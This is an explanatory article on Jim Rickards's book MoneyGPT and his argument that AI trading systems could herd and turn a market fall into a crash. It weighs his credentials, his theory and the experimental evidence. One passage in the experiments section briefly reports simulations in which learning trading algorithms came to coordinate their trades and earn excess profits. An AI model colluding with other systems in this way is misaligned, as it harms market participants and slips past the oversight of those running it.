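# Jim Rickards's warning in "MoneyGPT" that AI threatens financial stability

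## Jim Rickards, his view of financial crises and the contents of the book

*MoneyGPT: AI and the Threat to the Global Economy*, published in November 2024, is a book by James Rickards, an American lawyer, newsletter editor and author of popular books on financial crises. Rickards argues that AI systems that trade alike could turn a market fall into a collapse, and that using AI in nuclear decisions would make war more likely. Both dangers could arise without a fault in the software. According to the summary on Penguin Random House's page for the book, the trouble is that AI "will function exactly as intended".

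Most of the financial argument in *MoneyGPT* is older than Rickards's interest in AI. In *Jim Rickards* (2024), an interview on the podcast The James Altucher Show, the host suggested that the book began as one about risks in the financial system and that AI then came to dominate it, and Rickards agreed. The older argument goes back to the failure of a hedge fund in 1998.

### Long-Term Capital Management

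Rickards was general counsel of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), and he negotiated for it when the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought Wall Street's banks together to rescue it. LTCM bet that small price gaps between nearly identical bonds would close, and it borrowed heavily to make the trades worthwhile. Other hedge funds and the trading desks of banks had made many of the same trades. In August 1998 Russia defaulted on part of its debt, frightened investors rushed into the safest bonds, and the gaps widened. Everyone who held the positions wanted to sell them to the same few buyers, which widened the gaps further. LTCM lost more than $4 billion within months, and 14 banks and brokers put in about $3.6 billion to prevent a disorderly collapse.

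Borrowing explains the speed. A fund with $25 of assets for each $1 of its own capital, roughly LTCM's position at the start of 1998, owes $24. If the assets lose 2 percent, they are worth $24.50, and the fund has lost half its capital and now has $49 of assets per dollar of capital. To get back to 25 to 1, it must sell almost half of its assets into a market that is already falling. Those sales push prices down further and force more sales. Herding, in which many investors make the same trade at the same time, made this feedback loop powerful. The lessons Rickards drew for Congress in 2009 covered bad risk models, too much borrowing and derivatives traded outside exchanges. Oddly, he left out herding, the part of the LTCM story closest to *MoneyGPT*.

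After LTCM he consulted for US intelligence and defence agencies, and he now edits *Strategic Intelligence*, a financial newsletter. He and his publishers repeatedly cite two episodes from his consulting years as reasons to listen to him.

### Project Prophesy

The CIA's Project Prophesy studied whether terrorists or their friends might trade on advance knowledge of an attack, and whether anyone could spot the trades in time. Nearly all the public detail about Rickards's part in it comes from Rickards himself. According to his book *The Death of Money* (2014), the project began in April 2002 under Randy Tauss, a CIA analyst, and drew on almost two hundred finance professionals. Rickards joined in 2003. A smaller team then built a working system that compared each stock's trading with its normal pattern and flashed red when the trading was unusual and no news explained it.

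Rickards's best evidence that the system worked is a single signal. On August 7, 2006, it flashed red on American Airlines, and a colleague, Chris Ray, recorded the alert in an email. Three days later British police broke up a plot to bomb transatlantic flights. Rickards is clear that the signal played no part in foiling the plot, but he states as fact that an associate of the plotters had started the trading, without identifying a trader. He also doesn't say how often the system raised false alarms. It was built around some four hundred stocks, which makes about 100,000 stock-days a year, so a false alarm on one stock-day in ten thousand would still produce ten a year. There are many airline plots and scares, and one of those false alarms could easily fall near an arrest. By his account, the CIA lost interest in 2007 after a senior official worried about how newspapers would describe the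 programme.

The project assumed that somebody had traded on advance knowledge of the attacks of September 11, 2001, but the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry, concluded otherwise. Traders had bought unusual numbers of put options, which pay off when a share falls, on the parent companies of United Airlines on September 6 and American Airlines on September 10. Investigators found that a single U.S. institution with no conceivable tie to al-Qaeda had bought 95 percent of the United puts, as part of a strategy that also included buying 115,000 shares of American. They traced much of the trading in American to a newsletter that had recommended it to subscribers the day before.

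Rickards rejects this. He argues that a small informed trade came first and that professionals noticed and copied it, so most of the buyers would be innocent anyway. He also complains that the Commission left the United puts of September 7 unexplained. He relies on Poteshman (2006), *Unusual Option Market Activity and the Terrorist Attacks of September 11, 2001*, a statistical study that found option buying consistent with advance knowledge. The Commission has the stronger argument. The study is serious work, but it measured how unusual the volumes were, while the investigators asked the buyers why they had bought. A problem with the copying theory is that every innocent buyer the investigators find counts as support for it. The theory also requires a guilty first trade. US brokers keep records of their customers' orders, and a search of more than 9.5 million transactions did not find such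 a trade.

Rickards's role at the CIA has also grown in later accounts. In the 2014 book, Ray "designed the algorithms and the signal engine", while Rickards supplied market expertise, behavioural modelling and the choice of targets. Ten years later, Rickards said on The James Altucher Show, "I built AI models for the CIA". Accounts of his recruitment differ too. According to the book, he was recruited at a financiers' gathering in the Caribbean, after he talked about converting Citibank's Pakistani business to Islamic banking in the 1980s. According to promotional copy at Fat Tail Daily, a newsletter publisher's site, the CIA noticed his work on complexity theory, which he took up after LTCM cost him 92 percent of his wealth. By June 2026 a press release, GlobeNewswire's *What Do Insiders Know That Public Investors Don't?* (2026), carried the byline "Ex-CIA Jim Rickards", although his own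 book describes him as an outside expert among other Wall Street volunteers.

### The 2009 war game

Rickards's other credential is better documented, or at least the event behind it is. Politico reported in April 2009 that the Pentagon had held a war game about economic attack, and CBS News also ran the story, as *Pentagon Preps For Economic Warfare*. The Office of the Secretary of Defense hosted the game on March 17 and 18 at a Johns Hopkins University laboratory in Maryland. Hedge-fund managers, professors and bankers played five teams: the United States, Russia, China, East Asia and everyone else. Referees judged the effect of each move. The scenarios included a collapse of North Korea, Russian manipulation of gas prices and rising tension between China and Taiwan. China won, largely because the American and Russian teams focused on damaging each other.

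A spokesperson for the laboratory confirmed the game and called it the first purely economic one held there. A Pentagon spokesman said only that he was not aware of it. The story does not name Rickards, but he has described himself as a facilitator of the game, and there is no particular reason to doubt that he took part. The game is a limited credential for *MoneyGPT*, however. Its players were people making deliberate moves on behalf of states, so it is relevant to his fear that an enemy might attack markets on purpose, but it did not test automated selling.

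### Why he expects crashes

Rickards presented the theory behind all his books to Congress in September 2009, when a House subcommittee was examining the role of risk models in the financial crisis. He criticized value at risk, or VaR, then the most widely used of these models. A bank with a one-day VaR of $200 million at the 99 percent level expects to lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred, but VaR does not measure how much more.

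VaR models usually assume that price changes follow a bell curve, on which very large moves almost never happen. Rickards (2009), in *The Risks of Financial Modeling*, objected that markets do not behave like this, because traders react to one another. They ignore news for a while and then all respond to it at once, so prices jump. He proposed a power law in place of the bell curve:

P(loss greater than x) ∝ x^(−a)

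The exponent a determines how quickly large losses become rare. Studies of daily share prices often put it near 3, which makes a fall twice as large 2³ = 8 times as rare. If the market drops by more than 5 percent in a day once every three years, it should drop by more than 10 percent once in 24 years and by more than 20 percent once in about 190. Under a bell curve with a typical daily move of 1 percent, a 10 percent drop should not occur even in many times the age of the universe. Rickards told Congress that a bell curve predicts a crash like that of October 1987, when the market lost 22.6 percent in a day, about once every thousand years, but it makes such a crash far rarer than that.

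He was right about this, and many others agreed. VaR's defenders responded to a slightly different criticism. The briefing in the House Committee on Science and Technology's *The Risks of Financial Modeling* (2010), the record of the same hearing, includes the economist Philippe Jorion's reply that VaR was never meant to describe the worst possible outcome, and that computing it forces a bank to look at its risks. This is a fair defence of VaR, but it does little to justify the regulators' decision to let banks use it to set their capital.

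Rickards then explained why markets should follow a power law. He holds that they are in a critical state, in which a small disturbance can set off a change of any size. He compares them to uranium, where a stray particle sets off little in a small pile but can start a chain reaction in a large enough one. He therefore thinks the trigger of a crash matters less than the condition of the system. Subprime mortgages set off the crisis in 2007, but in his view emerging markets or commercial property could have done so too. He admitted that nobody can test this theory in a laboratory. He inferred it from the presence of power laws in earthquakes, forest fires and city sizes, and from its fit with the history of crashes. The inference is weaker than it sounds, because several different processes produce power laws, and finding one in share prices does not show which process is at work.

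Rickards's boldest claim, which he made to Congress, is that the risk of catastrophe grows much faster than the financial system. If the value of derivatives grows tenfold, he said, "you may be increasing risk by a factor of 10,000". He gave the example of a ship whose hold has three watertight compartments. If the bulkheads are removed, a hole that would have flooded one compartment sinks the ship. The analogy is a good one, and it supports the remedies he proposed at the time, which were to separate deposit-taking banks from trading, move derivatives onto exchanges and limit borrowing.

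It does not support the 10,000-fold figure. If a market ten times as large means ten times as many draws from the same curve, with a = 3, the largest expected loss rises by a factor of 10^(1/3), or a little over two. For risk to rise 10,000-fold, it would have to grow with the fourth power of market size, and the testimony contains no measurement of that. Rickards also said that the size of the system limits the worst outcome. That limit would grow only in proportion to the system unless it included the wider damage to jobs and output, which he did not estimate.

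Rickards conceded that finance has no equivalent of the Richter scale for measuring the size of the system. In 2009 he pointed to financial assets, derivatives and borrowing together. By 2014 he had settled on the gross notional value of derivatives, then above $650 trillion, or more than nine times world output. Notional value is the sum on which a contract's payments are calculated, and it is usually far more than anyone can lose. On an interest-rate swap with a notional value of $100 million, a difference of one percentage point between the two rates moves $1 million a year. Many contracts also cancel each other out, and Rickards himself told Congress that netting them through a clearinghouse can cut gross risk by 90 percent or more. He prefers the gross figure because offsetting contracts stop offsetting once a party to them fails, as happened in 2008. But by his own rule of thumb, a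 tenfold difference in measured size means a ten-thousandfold difference in risk. Because size is also the theory's least certain input, the theory cannot be used to determine how much danger there is.

A power law also cannot predict when a crash will happen or what will trigger it. Rickards acknowledged this in his 2009 testimony, saying that power curves have "low predictive value", though engineers can still build for an earthquake without knowing its date. This was the most careful statement in the testimony. Five years later, he wrote that complexity theory had greater predictive power than conventional methods, and his dated forecasts reflect this later confidence.

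### Two books that prepared the argument

*The Road to Ruin* (2016) is about what governments do once a panic has started. Rickards argued that in the next crisis authorities will not be able to print enough money to meet everyone's demand for cash, so they will stop people from withdrawing it. If they suspend withdrawals from money market funds, people will go to their banks; if they limit bank withdrawals, people will sell shares; and then the exchanges must close too. He called this spreading freeze "ice-nine", after the form of ice in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that freezes all the water it touches. There is some support for the mechanism. From 2014 US rules allowed money market funds to suspend withdrawals when their cash ran low, and regulators dropped the provision in 2023, after the panic of March 2020 had suggested that investors run early to avoid being locked in. The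 book places this argument within a much less plausible story about a global elite that wants world money and world taxation. Kirkus Reviews (2016) found it interesting mainly where the conspiracy gave way to complexity theory. In *MoneyGPT*, Rickards returns to the freeze when he discusses circuit breakers, the rules that halt trading after a set fall, which he thinks do little more than delay the problem.

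In *Aftermath* (2019), Rickards argued that selling in a crisis would come from index funds, which hold every share in an index whether or not its price is sensible, and from automated trading. Kirkus Reviews (2019) highlighted his warnings about passive investing and about reliance on algorithms and "robo-advisers", programs that manage savings by rule. When savers withdraw money, an index fund sells some of every share it holds, and Rickards asks who will be left to buy. The worry is reasonable, but index funds sell because their investors withdraw money, not because prices have fallen, and many investors leave their money in. A robo-adviser that keeps a fixed share of a portfolio in stocks will even buy more after prices fall. Rickards's argument in *MoneyGPT* requires a machine that decides to sell on its own, and he gives AI that role.

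### The plan of *MoneyGPT*

The introduction lays out five chapters. Chapter 1 covers capital markets (stocks, bonds, commodities and currencies) and presents the trading argument, using the crash of 1987 as the model for "selling causing selling". Chapters 2 and 3 turn to banking. In *MoneyGPT*, Rickards (2024) separates banking from capital markets because their panics differ. A stock market crash is sudden and public, while a run on banks builds slowly, mostly out of sight of depositors and regulators, until cash runs short. Each can set off the other, and he expects AI to speed up both. He also describes criminals who place bets and then plant false news for trading programs to read.

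Chapter 4 is about national security. It covers AI on the battlefield, AI that helps governments design financial sanctions, AI as a weapon for destroying an enemy's markets, and his warning about nuclear war. Chapter 5 is about censorship, bias and confabulation, his preferred word for what most people call AI hallucination, in which a model presents invented content as fact. Much of this chapter's case depends on his politics. He blames the faults of AI writing on training data (the text from which a model learns), which he thinks is full of mainstream falsehoods about Covid, climate change and the war in Ukraine. He sees the war as a response to Western provocation. Readers who do not share those views have less reason to accept his account of the bias, but the simpler point that a model repeats errors in its training data does not depend on his politics.

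## How AI trading could turn a market fall into a crash

Rickards's trading argument starts with a fund that sensibly sells when prices begin to fall, waits in cash and buys again near the bottom. A single fund can do this without much effect on anyone else, but if every fund does it, they push prices down on one another and most of them sell far too low. Expecting the strategy to work for every fund is an example of the fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that what works for one person works when everyone does it. Rickards usually explains it with a sports crowd, where a fan who stands up gets a better view only if the rest of the stadium doesn't stand too.

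Rickards admits that panics of this kind are centuries old. In *AI And The Global Economy*, Marr (2024) quotes him as saying that AI adds speed, amplification and "the recursive function", his term for a feedback loop.

### From one sale to a crash

Rickards gave his latest version of the mechanism in *When the Robots All Sell* (October 2026). He begins with a harmless program that warns a trader when a stock has dropped 2 percent. A programmer then lets it sell at that point without asking, which makes it work as a stop-loss order, a standing instruction to sell an asset once its price falls to a set level. More elaborate systems weigh thousands of factors, and some hedge funds already let them buy and sell without human intervention. If the results are good, investors invest more money.

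The argument depends most on his claim that these systems are nearly identical. According to Rickards, their designers learned the same factors in the same business schools and weight them with the same statistics, and risk managers impose the same stop-loss limits. The systems process the same news at the same moment, and much of their training data comes from the same web pages. A fall therefore triggers the same sale at many firms without any coordination.

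Rickards thinks there are no longer willing buyers for what AI trading programs sell in a falling market. On The James Altucher Show, he recalled the specialists of the New York Stock Exchange, floor traders who each had the privilege of making the market in a stock and had to buy when everyone else was selling. He sees no equivalent in the programs, and no contrarian who would treat a 20 percent fall as a chance to buy at a bargain. So each fall in prices causes more selling, which pushes prices down further.

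A small market fall can become a crash if many funds are set to sell at the same point. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 funds can sell, each sale lowers the price by 0.3 percentage points, and a shock takes 2 percent off the market. If every fund has its stop-loss at 2 percent, all 100 sell and the total fall is 2 + (100 × 0.3) = 32 percent.

Now spread the stop-losses evenly between 0 and 60 percent. Each further point of decline reaches 100/60 funds, whose sales lower the price by another half a point. The total fall d is then the solution of

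d = 2 + 0.5d

which is 4 percent. The shock causes one point of selling, that point causes half a point more, and the process dies out after about seven funds have sold. The funds and the shock are the same in both cases.

| Where the stop-losses are | Funds that sell | Total fall |
|---|---|---|
| All at 2% | 100 | 32% |
| Spread from 0 to 30% | 100 | 32% |
| Spread from 0 to 40% | 20 | 8% |
| Spread from 0 to 60% | about 7 | 4% |

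In the second row, stop-losses range from 0 to 30 percent, which is too little variety to stop the selling. Each point of decline causes another full point, so the selling continues until every fund is out of the market. The illustration leaves out bargain hunters, who would soften the fall, and the tendency of each sale to move prices further in a panic, which would deepen it.

Rickards has described the trigger points in two ways. In an article quoted in Sharp's *The Hidden Dangers Of AI In Finance* (2025), he wrote that they vary from system to system but that "all will be triggered eventually". By October 2026 he was describing them as the same across systems. The earlier description is more realistic, but it doesn't follow that every system will be triggered, since 93 funds never sell in the last row of the table. To make his case, he would have to show that real funds' selling points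 are close together, and he offers no data on this.

He also told The James Altucher Show that the main culprit in LTCM's failure was the lack of a good stop-loss. That may well be right, and it illustrates the fallacy of composition, because a stop-loss might have saved that one fund but he fears what happens when everyone has one.

### How much AI decides today

In a February 2026 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Rickards said that AI now makes most trading decisions, and noted that more than 95 percent of trading on the New York Stock Exchange is automated. Sharp (2025), in *Rickards on Existential AI Risks*, quotes him making the stronger claim that "trading has been handed over to AI".

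The 95 percent figure cannot support this. When a pension fund manager decides to sell a million shares, a program usually splits the order into small pieces, and each piece counts as automated trading even though a person made the decision. Many automated strategies also buy after a fall, betting that prices will return to normal. Rickards also defines AI very broadly, including even the light on his refrigerator that tells him to change the water filter.

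Nobody has published a good count of trades that AI makes without human approval. Sharp, who shares Rickards's worry, conceded that outsiders don't know how deeply firms have built language models into their trading programs. The closest measure is a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Firms reported some automated decision-making in 55 percent of their uses of AI, but full autonomy in only 2 percent. The survey is two years old and covered everything from fraud detection to customer service, so the share in trading could be much higher now. Rickards is right that some funds let AI trade without human approval, but his claim that AI makes most of the decisions is a guess.

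### The crash of October 1987

Rickards's main precedent is the collapse of the Dow Jones Industrial Average on October 19, 1987. In the introduction to *MoneyGPT*, he blames portfolio insurance, a service that promised large investors protection against falling prices. By his account, the insurers bought put options after an initial decline, the sellers of those options sold stocks short to protect themselves, and the resulting fall led the insurers to buy more puts.

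The official inquiry, by the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), described a different trade. Its report, known as the Brady report after the Task Force's chairman, found that the insurers mainly sold index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index. They used a formula to decide how much to sell as the market fell. A member of the Task Force's staff explains in Stories.Finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash* that the insurers were trying to imitate a put option without paying for one.

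The difference supports Rickards's argument better than his own version does. The seller of a real put must honour the agreed price whatever the market does, but the imitation works only if the investor can keep finding buyers as prices fall. Investors were protecting $60 billion to $90 billion of shares in this way, and each assumed that the market could absorb its own sales. The Task Force called this an "illusion of liquidity". It is a clear case of the fallacy of composition, because a market that can absorb one investor's sales may not be able to absorb everyone's at once.

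On the Monday of the crash, portfolio insurers sold futures equivalent to $4 billion of stock, more than 40 percent of futures volume excluding the exchange's own floor traders. Three of them also sold almost $2 billion of shares directly. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between the futures and stock markets, bought the cheap futures and sold stocks, which spread the selling to New York. The insurers still fell far behind their formulas, which called for $20 billion to $30 billion of sales within a few days.

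The behavior of human traders supports Rickards's argument less well, because the market crashed even though it had the human buyers whose absence he now regrets. The specialists bought $486 million of stock that Monday, a small sum against such selling. In a sample of 50 large stocks, 30 percent of the specialists sold more than they bought, and on Tuesday the specialists as a group sold more than $450 million. Some professional investors saw that the insurers would have to sell and sold ahead of them. There were also contrarians in the futures market, where the group that the Task Force classed as trading-oriented investors bought about $4.5 billion on Monday and sold $2.6 billion.

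The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC 1988) doubted that selling by formula explained the crash at all. It argued that the supposed spiral was at most a brief and limited realignment of futures and stock prices, and blamed a general drop in what investors thought shares were worth. The steep falls in Tokyo and London, where portfolio insurance was rare, lend this some support. But a change of opinion about value can hardly explain why the Dow lost 11.2 percent in Monday's last hour and opened 12.1 percent higher on Tuesday. Mechanical selling probably made a serious fall much worse, which is roughly what Rickards's argument requires.

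### Bank runs and planted news

Rickards extends the argument to banks, citing Silicon Valley Bank, which he told Marr collapsed in two days. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds and a plan to raise capital. Most of its depositors were technology companies and their investors, with balances far above the insured limit of $250,000. They withdrew $42 billion the next day and had asked for about $100 billion more by the time regulators closed the bank on the morning of March 10.

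AI had no known part in this, as people with phones and group chats were fast enough without it. A program that manages a company's cash could be faster still, and if many companies used similar programs, a run might take minutes. Such similarity may be more dangerous in banking than in the stock market, because a falling share price eventually attracts buyers who think the shares are cheap, while a depositor gains nothing by staying in a bank that might fail.

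He also expects people to cause panics on purpose. A fictional scenario in the book builds on his idea of criminals who bet on a fall and then plant false news. As he and his interviewer describe it in The Singju Post, crooked hedge fund traders in Mallorca make a deepfake (an AI-generated imitation video) of a Federal Reserve chairman named Ray Dowell. They hack the Fed's website to post a matching press release, news channels repeat the story, and trading programs react within milliseconds. A Chinese cyber unit sees the market falling and joins in, breaking into Morgan Stanley's order system to sell the biggest technology stocks. In the end, a trader named Nick learns from Sarah, his robotic trading system, that regulators have closed his bank and he has only his gold left.

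Each element of the scenario is plausible on its own. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and reported explosions at the White House. US shares lost about 1 percent within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly once the agency denied the story. In May 2023, a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon, apparently made with AI, caused a smaller dip that also reversed. A false story doesn't last long when its supposed source can deny it, which is presumably why the scenario includes a hacked website and a second attacker.

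Rickards's real-life example is weaker than he makes it sound. He recalled a faulty system at the broker Knight flooding the market with sell orders. But in that episode, in August 2012, the software also bought stocks and pushed some prices up. It cost Knight more than $440 million and did not bring down the market.

The ending of the scenario also leaves out a possible government rescue. Two days after Silicon Valley Bank failed, the US government guaranteed all of its deposits, including those above the insured limit. Another such guarantee is not certain, but a government that saw a deliberate attack on its banks would have a strong reason to offer one.

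### What regulators think

Regulators and academics had worried about firms using the same models for years before *MoneyGPT*. Gary Gensler, who later chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and Lily Bailey argued in 2020 that deep learning could leave many firms relying on the same data and models. By 2023, when Axios published *How artificial intelligence could upend global financial stability*, Bank of England staff were warning that opaque trading models would make market reactions hard to predict.

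In reports published around the same time as the book, three official bodies shared Rickards's concern that AI could lead many firms into the same trade during a period of stress. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) published its report in October 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, in November 2024, and the Bank of England in April 2025. None of them forecast a crash, and the IMF weighed the danger against benefits such as better risk management and deeper markets.

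They also pay more attention than he does to how few companies supply AI. This is a better reason than the business-school curriculum to expect similar behavior. Firms with quite different strategies may all rent the same model, and a flaw or an update would then reach all of them at once.

Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook has been more even-handed than Rickards. In *A Policymaker's View of Financial Stability*, Cook (2025) said that generative AI could devise and carry out trading strategies that people cannot follow, but might also adjust in ways that steady prices. She cited research showing that older trading algorithms can cause needless price swings when many of them react to the same signal, but that in other cases they moved prices to the right level faster or removed price gaps between markets.

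### Experiments with AI traders

The most direct test of AI herding so far gives Rickards little support at first sight. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee repeated a well-known experiment on 32 finance professionals, this time using four language models. Traders deal in an asset that starts at a price of 50 and may turn out to be worth 0 or 100. Each gets a private signal that is right 70 percent of the time, sees what earlier traders did, and decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing. A trader who ignores the signal and follows the majority is herding.

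In the simpler version, the models followed their own signals in 61 percent of decisions, compared with 46 percent for the professionals. In the harder version, traders who received a signal knew that there was news, but the market maker, who sets the price, did not. Prices therefore adjusted slowly, and following the crowd could be profitable. In this version, the models followed their own signals in 97 percent of decisions and the professionals in 51 percent. The models never herded in either version, and the professionals did so in only about 5 or 6 percent of decisions. When the models traded against their own signal, they went against the crowd, which counts against Rickards's claim that there are no contrarians among the robots.

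The models behaved this well partly because they reasoned poorly. In slides for a June 2026 conference, Hansen and Lee (2026) gave the example of a trader who has seen four purchases and one sale, with the price at 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet valued the asset at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, as if the earlier trades meant nothing. The correct values, given those trades, were 96 and 83, so it should have bought either way. When the researchers added guidance on making the most profitable decision, the models herded in 47 percent of decisions. Their average payoff nearly quadrupled, which gives funds that adapt models for trading a reason to do the same.

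A larger problem with using the result against Rickards is that the experiment gives every trader a separate signal, while he fears that AI traders will all have the same one. Suppose 100 traders follow separate signals that are each right 70 percent of the time. When the asset is bad, about 70 sell and 30 buy. If they share a single signal, all 100 make the same trade without copying one another. Hansen and Lee say that they tested copying and left similar models aside. The Dallas Fed economist Haoyang Liu, commenting on the work in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, pointed out that almost everything an AI trader knows is public, so it is hard to say what its private signal would be.

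Other experiments suggest that AI traders may be less prone to bubbles than people but more alike in how they trade. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), language models stayed closer to an asset's underlying value than people did and produced no large bubbles, but their strategies varied less. *Machine Spirits* (2026) reports that in simulated markets of six AI agents, some models settled near the underlying value and others created speculative bubbles. Because the results depended heavily on the model, they are reassuring only if firms choose different models.

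Researchers have also found AI systems acting together. Hansen and Lee describe simulations by Dou and colleagues in which trading algorithms that learn by trial and error came to coordinate their trades and earn excess profits. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* covers a non-financial test in which groups of agents chose between two meaningless letters. When the agents ran on advanced models, each group settled on a single letter. The agents had only the majority to guide them, so the result is weak evidence about a market in which they also have news and prices. Nobody has yet shown a group of AI traders turning a small fall into a crash in the way Rickards describes, and the best-known experiment was not designed to look for it.

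### Slowing a market instead of stopping it

US exchanges halt all stock trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent in a day, again at 13 percent, and close for the day at 20 percent. Rickards thinks these circuit breakers will fail against AI. He argues that they exist to give people time to talk and find buyers, and that computers don't use the time that way.

He proposes what he calls a cybernetic system, from the Greek word for a helmsman, which would limit selling more tightly as the market falls. He compares it to tapping the brakes on an icy road. On The James Altucher Show, he said the exchange would fill only half of each sell order once the market was down 5 percent, so someone trying to sell 1,000 shares would sell 500 and the rest would wait in a queue. It would fill a tenth of each order at 10 percent and perhaps nothing at 15 percent.

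Ordinary trading halts have a better record than Rickards suggests. On Tuesday, October 20, 1987, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in index futures for 50 minutes, and the Dow rose 125 points while portfolio insurers were shut out. They started selling again when the market reopened, and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour, which fits his description of a halt as only a time-out. In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, automated selling helped drive US shares down about 9 percent before they rebounded. But a five-second pause in the main futures contract was enough to end that contract's fall, even though computers were on both sides of the market.

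A better objection to halts is that people who expect one rush to sell before it starts. During the 1987 crash, the last 100 points of the midday slide came after reports that the New York exchange might close. In January 2016, China introduced circuit breakers that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent move and closed the market after a 7 percent move. On the second day they were triggered, the market fell from the first limit to the second within a couple of minutes of reopening, and regulators dropped the scheme that week.

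Rickards's system has the same weakness. A fund that sees the market down 4.5 percent knows that half its order will soon go unfilled, so it has a strong reason to sell at once, and it faces the same choice again just before 10 percent. If the exchange fills only half of each order, a fund can also cheat by asking to sell 2,000 shares when it wants to sell 1,000. Reducing the filled portion of each order gradually as the market falls would weaken the rush to beat a threshold but would not stop funds from inflating their orders.

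Sellers can also move to another market, as the Task Force's account of that Tuesday shows. The New York exchange had barred brokers from using its automated order system for arbitrage on their own account, but left other trading open. With few arbitrageurs to buy the cheap futures, the futures market fell 27 percent between 10:00 and 12:15. Rickards's brakes would therefore have to work on stocks, futures and options at the same time.

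## What he says AI cannot do, and why he wants it kept out of nuclear decisions

Rickards's scenarios depend on there being no human buyer to spot a bargain when the market crashes and no human officer to doubt an alarm before a nuclear war. Both arguments assume that people have a kind of judgment that machines lack and can't acquire. He says AI has no common sense, cannot find anything new and repeats whatever its training data contains.

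### Common sense and the teapot

Rickards uses "common sense" to mean abductive logic, which is inference from incomplete evidence to the most plausible explanation. A doctor uses it to decide which illness best accounts for a patient's symptoms. His favorite illustration, in *Superintelligence Will Never Arrive* (July 2025), is a contest between a computer and a group of children aged 3 to 7. Both sides had to draw a circle using a ruler, a teapot or an irrelevant object such as a stove. He says the computer tried the ruler and failed, while the children traced the bottom of the teapot. He added that the result "will not vary in future contests" because nobody can program common sense.

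The experiment is real, but participants chose objects and did not draw anything. *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) describes a series of problems in which the usual tool was missing. The researchers asked 42 children, 30 adults and five language models to choose a substitute from three objects. In the circle problem, the missing tool was a compass. The ruler is associated with a compass but doesn't help draw a circle, while the teapot has a round base that can be traced. The researchers also asked which object goes best with the usual tool, which only requires knowing familiar associations. The scores are averages over all the problems.

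| | Chose the associated object when asked what goes with the tool | Chose the object that would do the job |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

Rickards is right that the children beat every model, but he described a difference in averages as one machine's complete failure, when the best model chose a workable object about three times in four. His prediction about future contests looks less accurate. The score rose from 9 percent for text-davinci-003 to 76 percent for GPT-4, which OpenAI released less than four months later. Today's models would probably choose the teapot, but that would prove little, because the paper is online and they may have learned the answer from it. Yiu and colleagues had this problem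 in another experiment, where some models cited the researchers' own earlier articles as the source of their answers.

That experiment supports Rickards better than the teapot does, though he doesn't mention it. Children played with a machine that lit up when they put certain blocks on it, and in some versions only a combination of blocks worked. Even four-year-olds worked out the rule by trying things. When the researchers described the children's observations to several language models, the models failed to infer the rule. Finding a hidden rule that explains a few observations is much closer to abduction than choosing a teapot is. Still, the models dated from 2023 or earlier, and the paper's title ends with the word "Yet". Programmers have also built limited forms of abduction since at least the 1980s, in medical software that looks for the disease that best explains a set of symptoms.

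### The law of conservation of information

Rickards bases his claim that AI cannot find new information on what he calls the Law of Conservation of Information in Search. He credits the law to William Dembski, whom he calls "my collaborator", and others. Dembski is a mathematician and philosopher at the Discovery Institute, an American organization that promotes intelligent design, the view that life shows evidence of a designer. He developed the law mainly as an argument against evolution by natural selection, and his *Nature's Missing Law of Information* still presents it as a limit on what natural processes can build.

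The underlying mathematics is short. Suppose that one of 1,000 boxes holds a prize. Opening a box at random, which Dembski calls blind search, succeeds with probability p = 1/1000. Now consider all the possible methods of choosing a box, including those that strongly favor one box. For every method that favors the right box, there is a matching one for each wrong box, so the average success rate over all the methods is still p. If a fraction f of them succeed with probability q or more, those methods alone contribute at least f × q to the average. Therefore

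f × q ≤ p, which means f ≤ p/q.

With q = 1/10, the fraction is at most (1/1000) ÷ (1/10) = 1/100. A person who picks a method at random has at most a 1 percent chance of getting one that finds the prize at least a tenth of the time.

Dembski's popular account, *Conservation of Information Made Simple* (Evolution News & Views, 2012), gives an example with a die. You want a 6, which a fair die gives you one time in six. Instead of rolling, you pick at random one of six machines, one for each number. Each machine produces its own number half the time and each other number a tenth of the time. The chance of picking the 6 machine and getting a 6 from it is 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12, and Dembski concludes that you are worse off than with the die. But he left out the chance of getting a 6 from one of the other five machines, which is 5/6 × 1/10 = 1/12. The total is 1/6, the same as with the die.

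None of this sets a special limit on machines. The result is an average over every possible method, most of them useless, and nobody chooses a research method that way. In *The Search for a Search*, Dembski and the engineer Robert Marks make the related claim that all strategies are equally good on average, but they limit it to searches "without prior information". An AI model has a great deal of prior information from its training, and it can get more by testing its guesses. Dembski agrees that informed searches do far better than blind ones, but argues that the information has to come from somewhere. That is just as true of a chemist's information. If the theorem ruled out discovery by AI, it would rule out discovery by people too. To exempt people, Rickards has to assume separately that human minds can create information from nothing, and he offers this only as his own view.

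In the 2025 article, Rickards dismissed as nonsense OpenAI head Sam Altman's prediction that AI would produce "novel insights" by 2026. Understanding AI (November 2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was found with the company's model Claude and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

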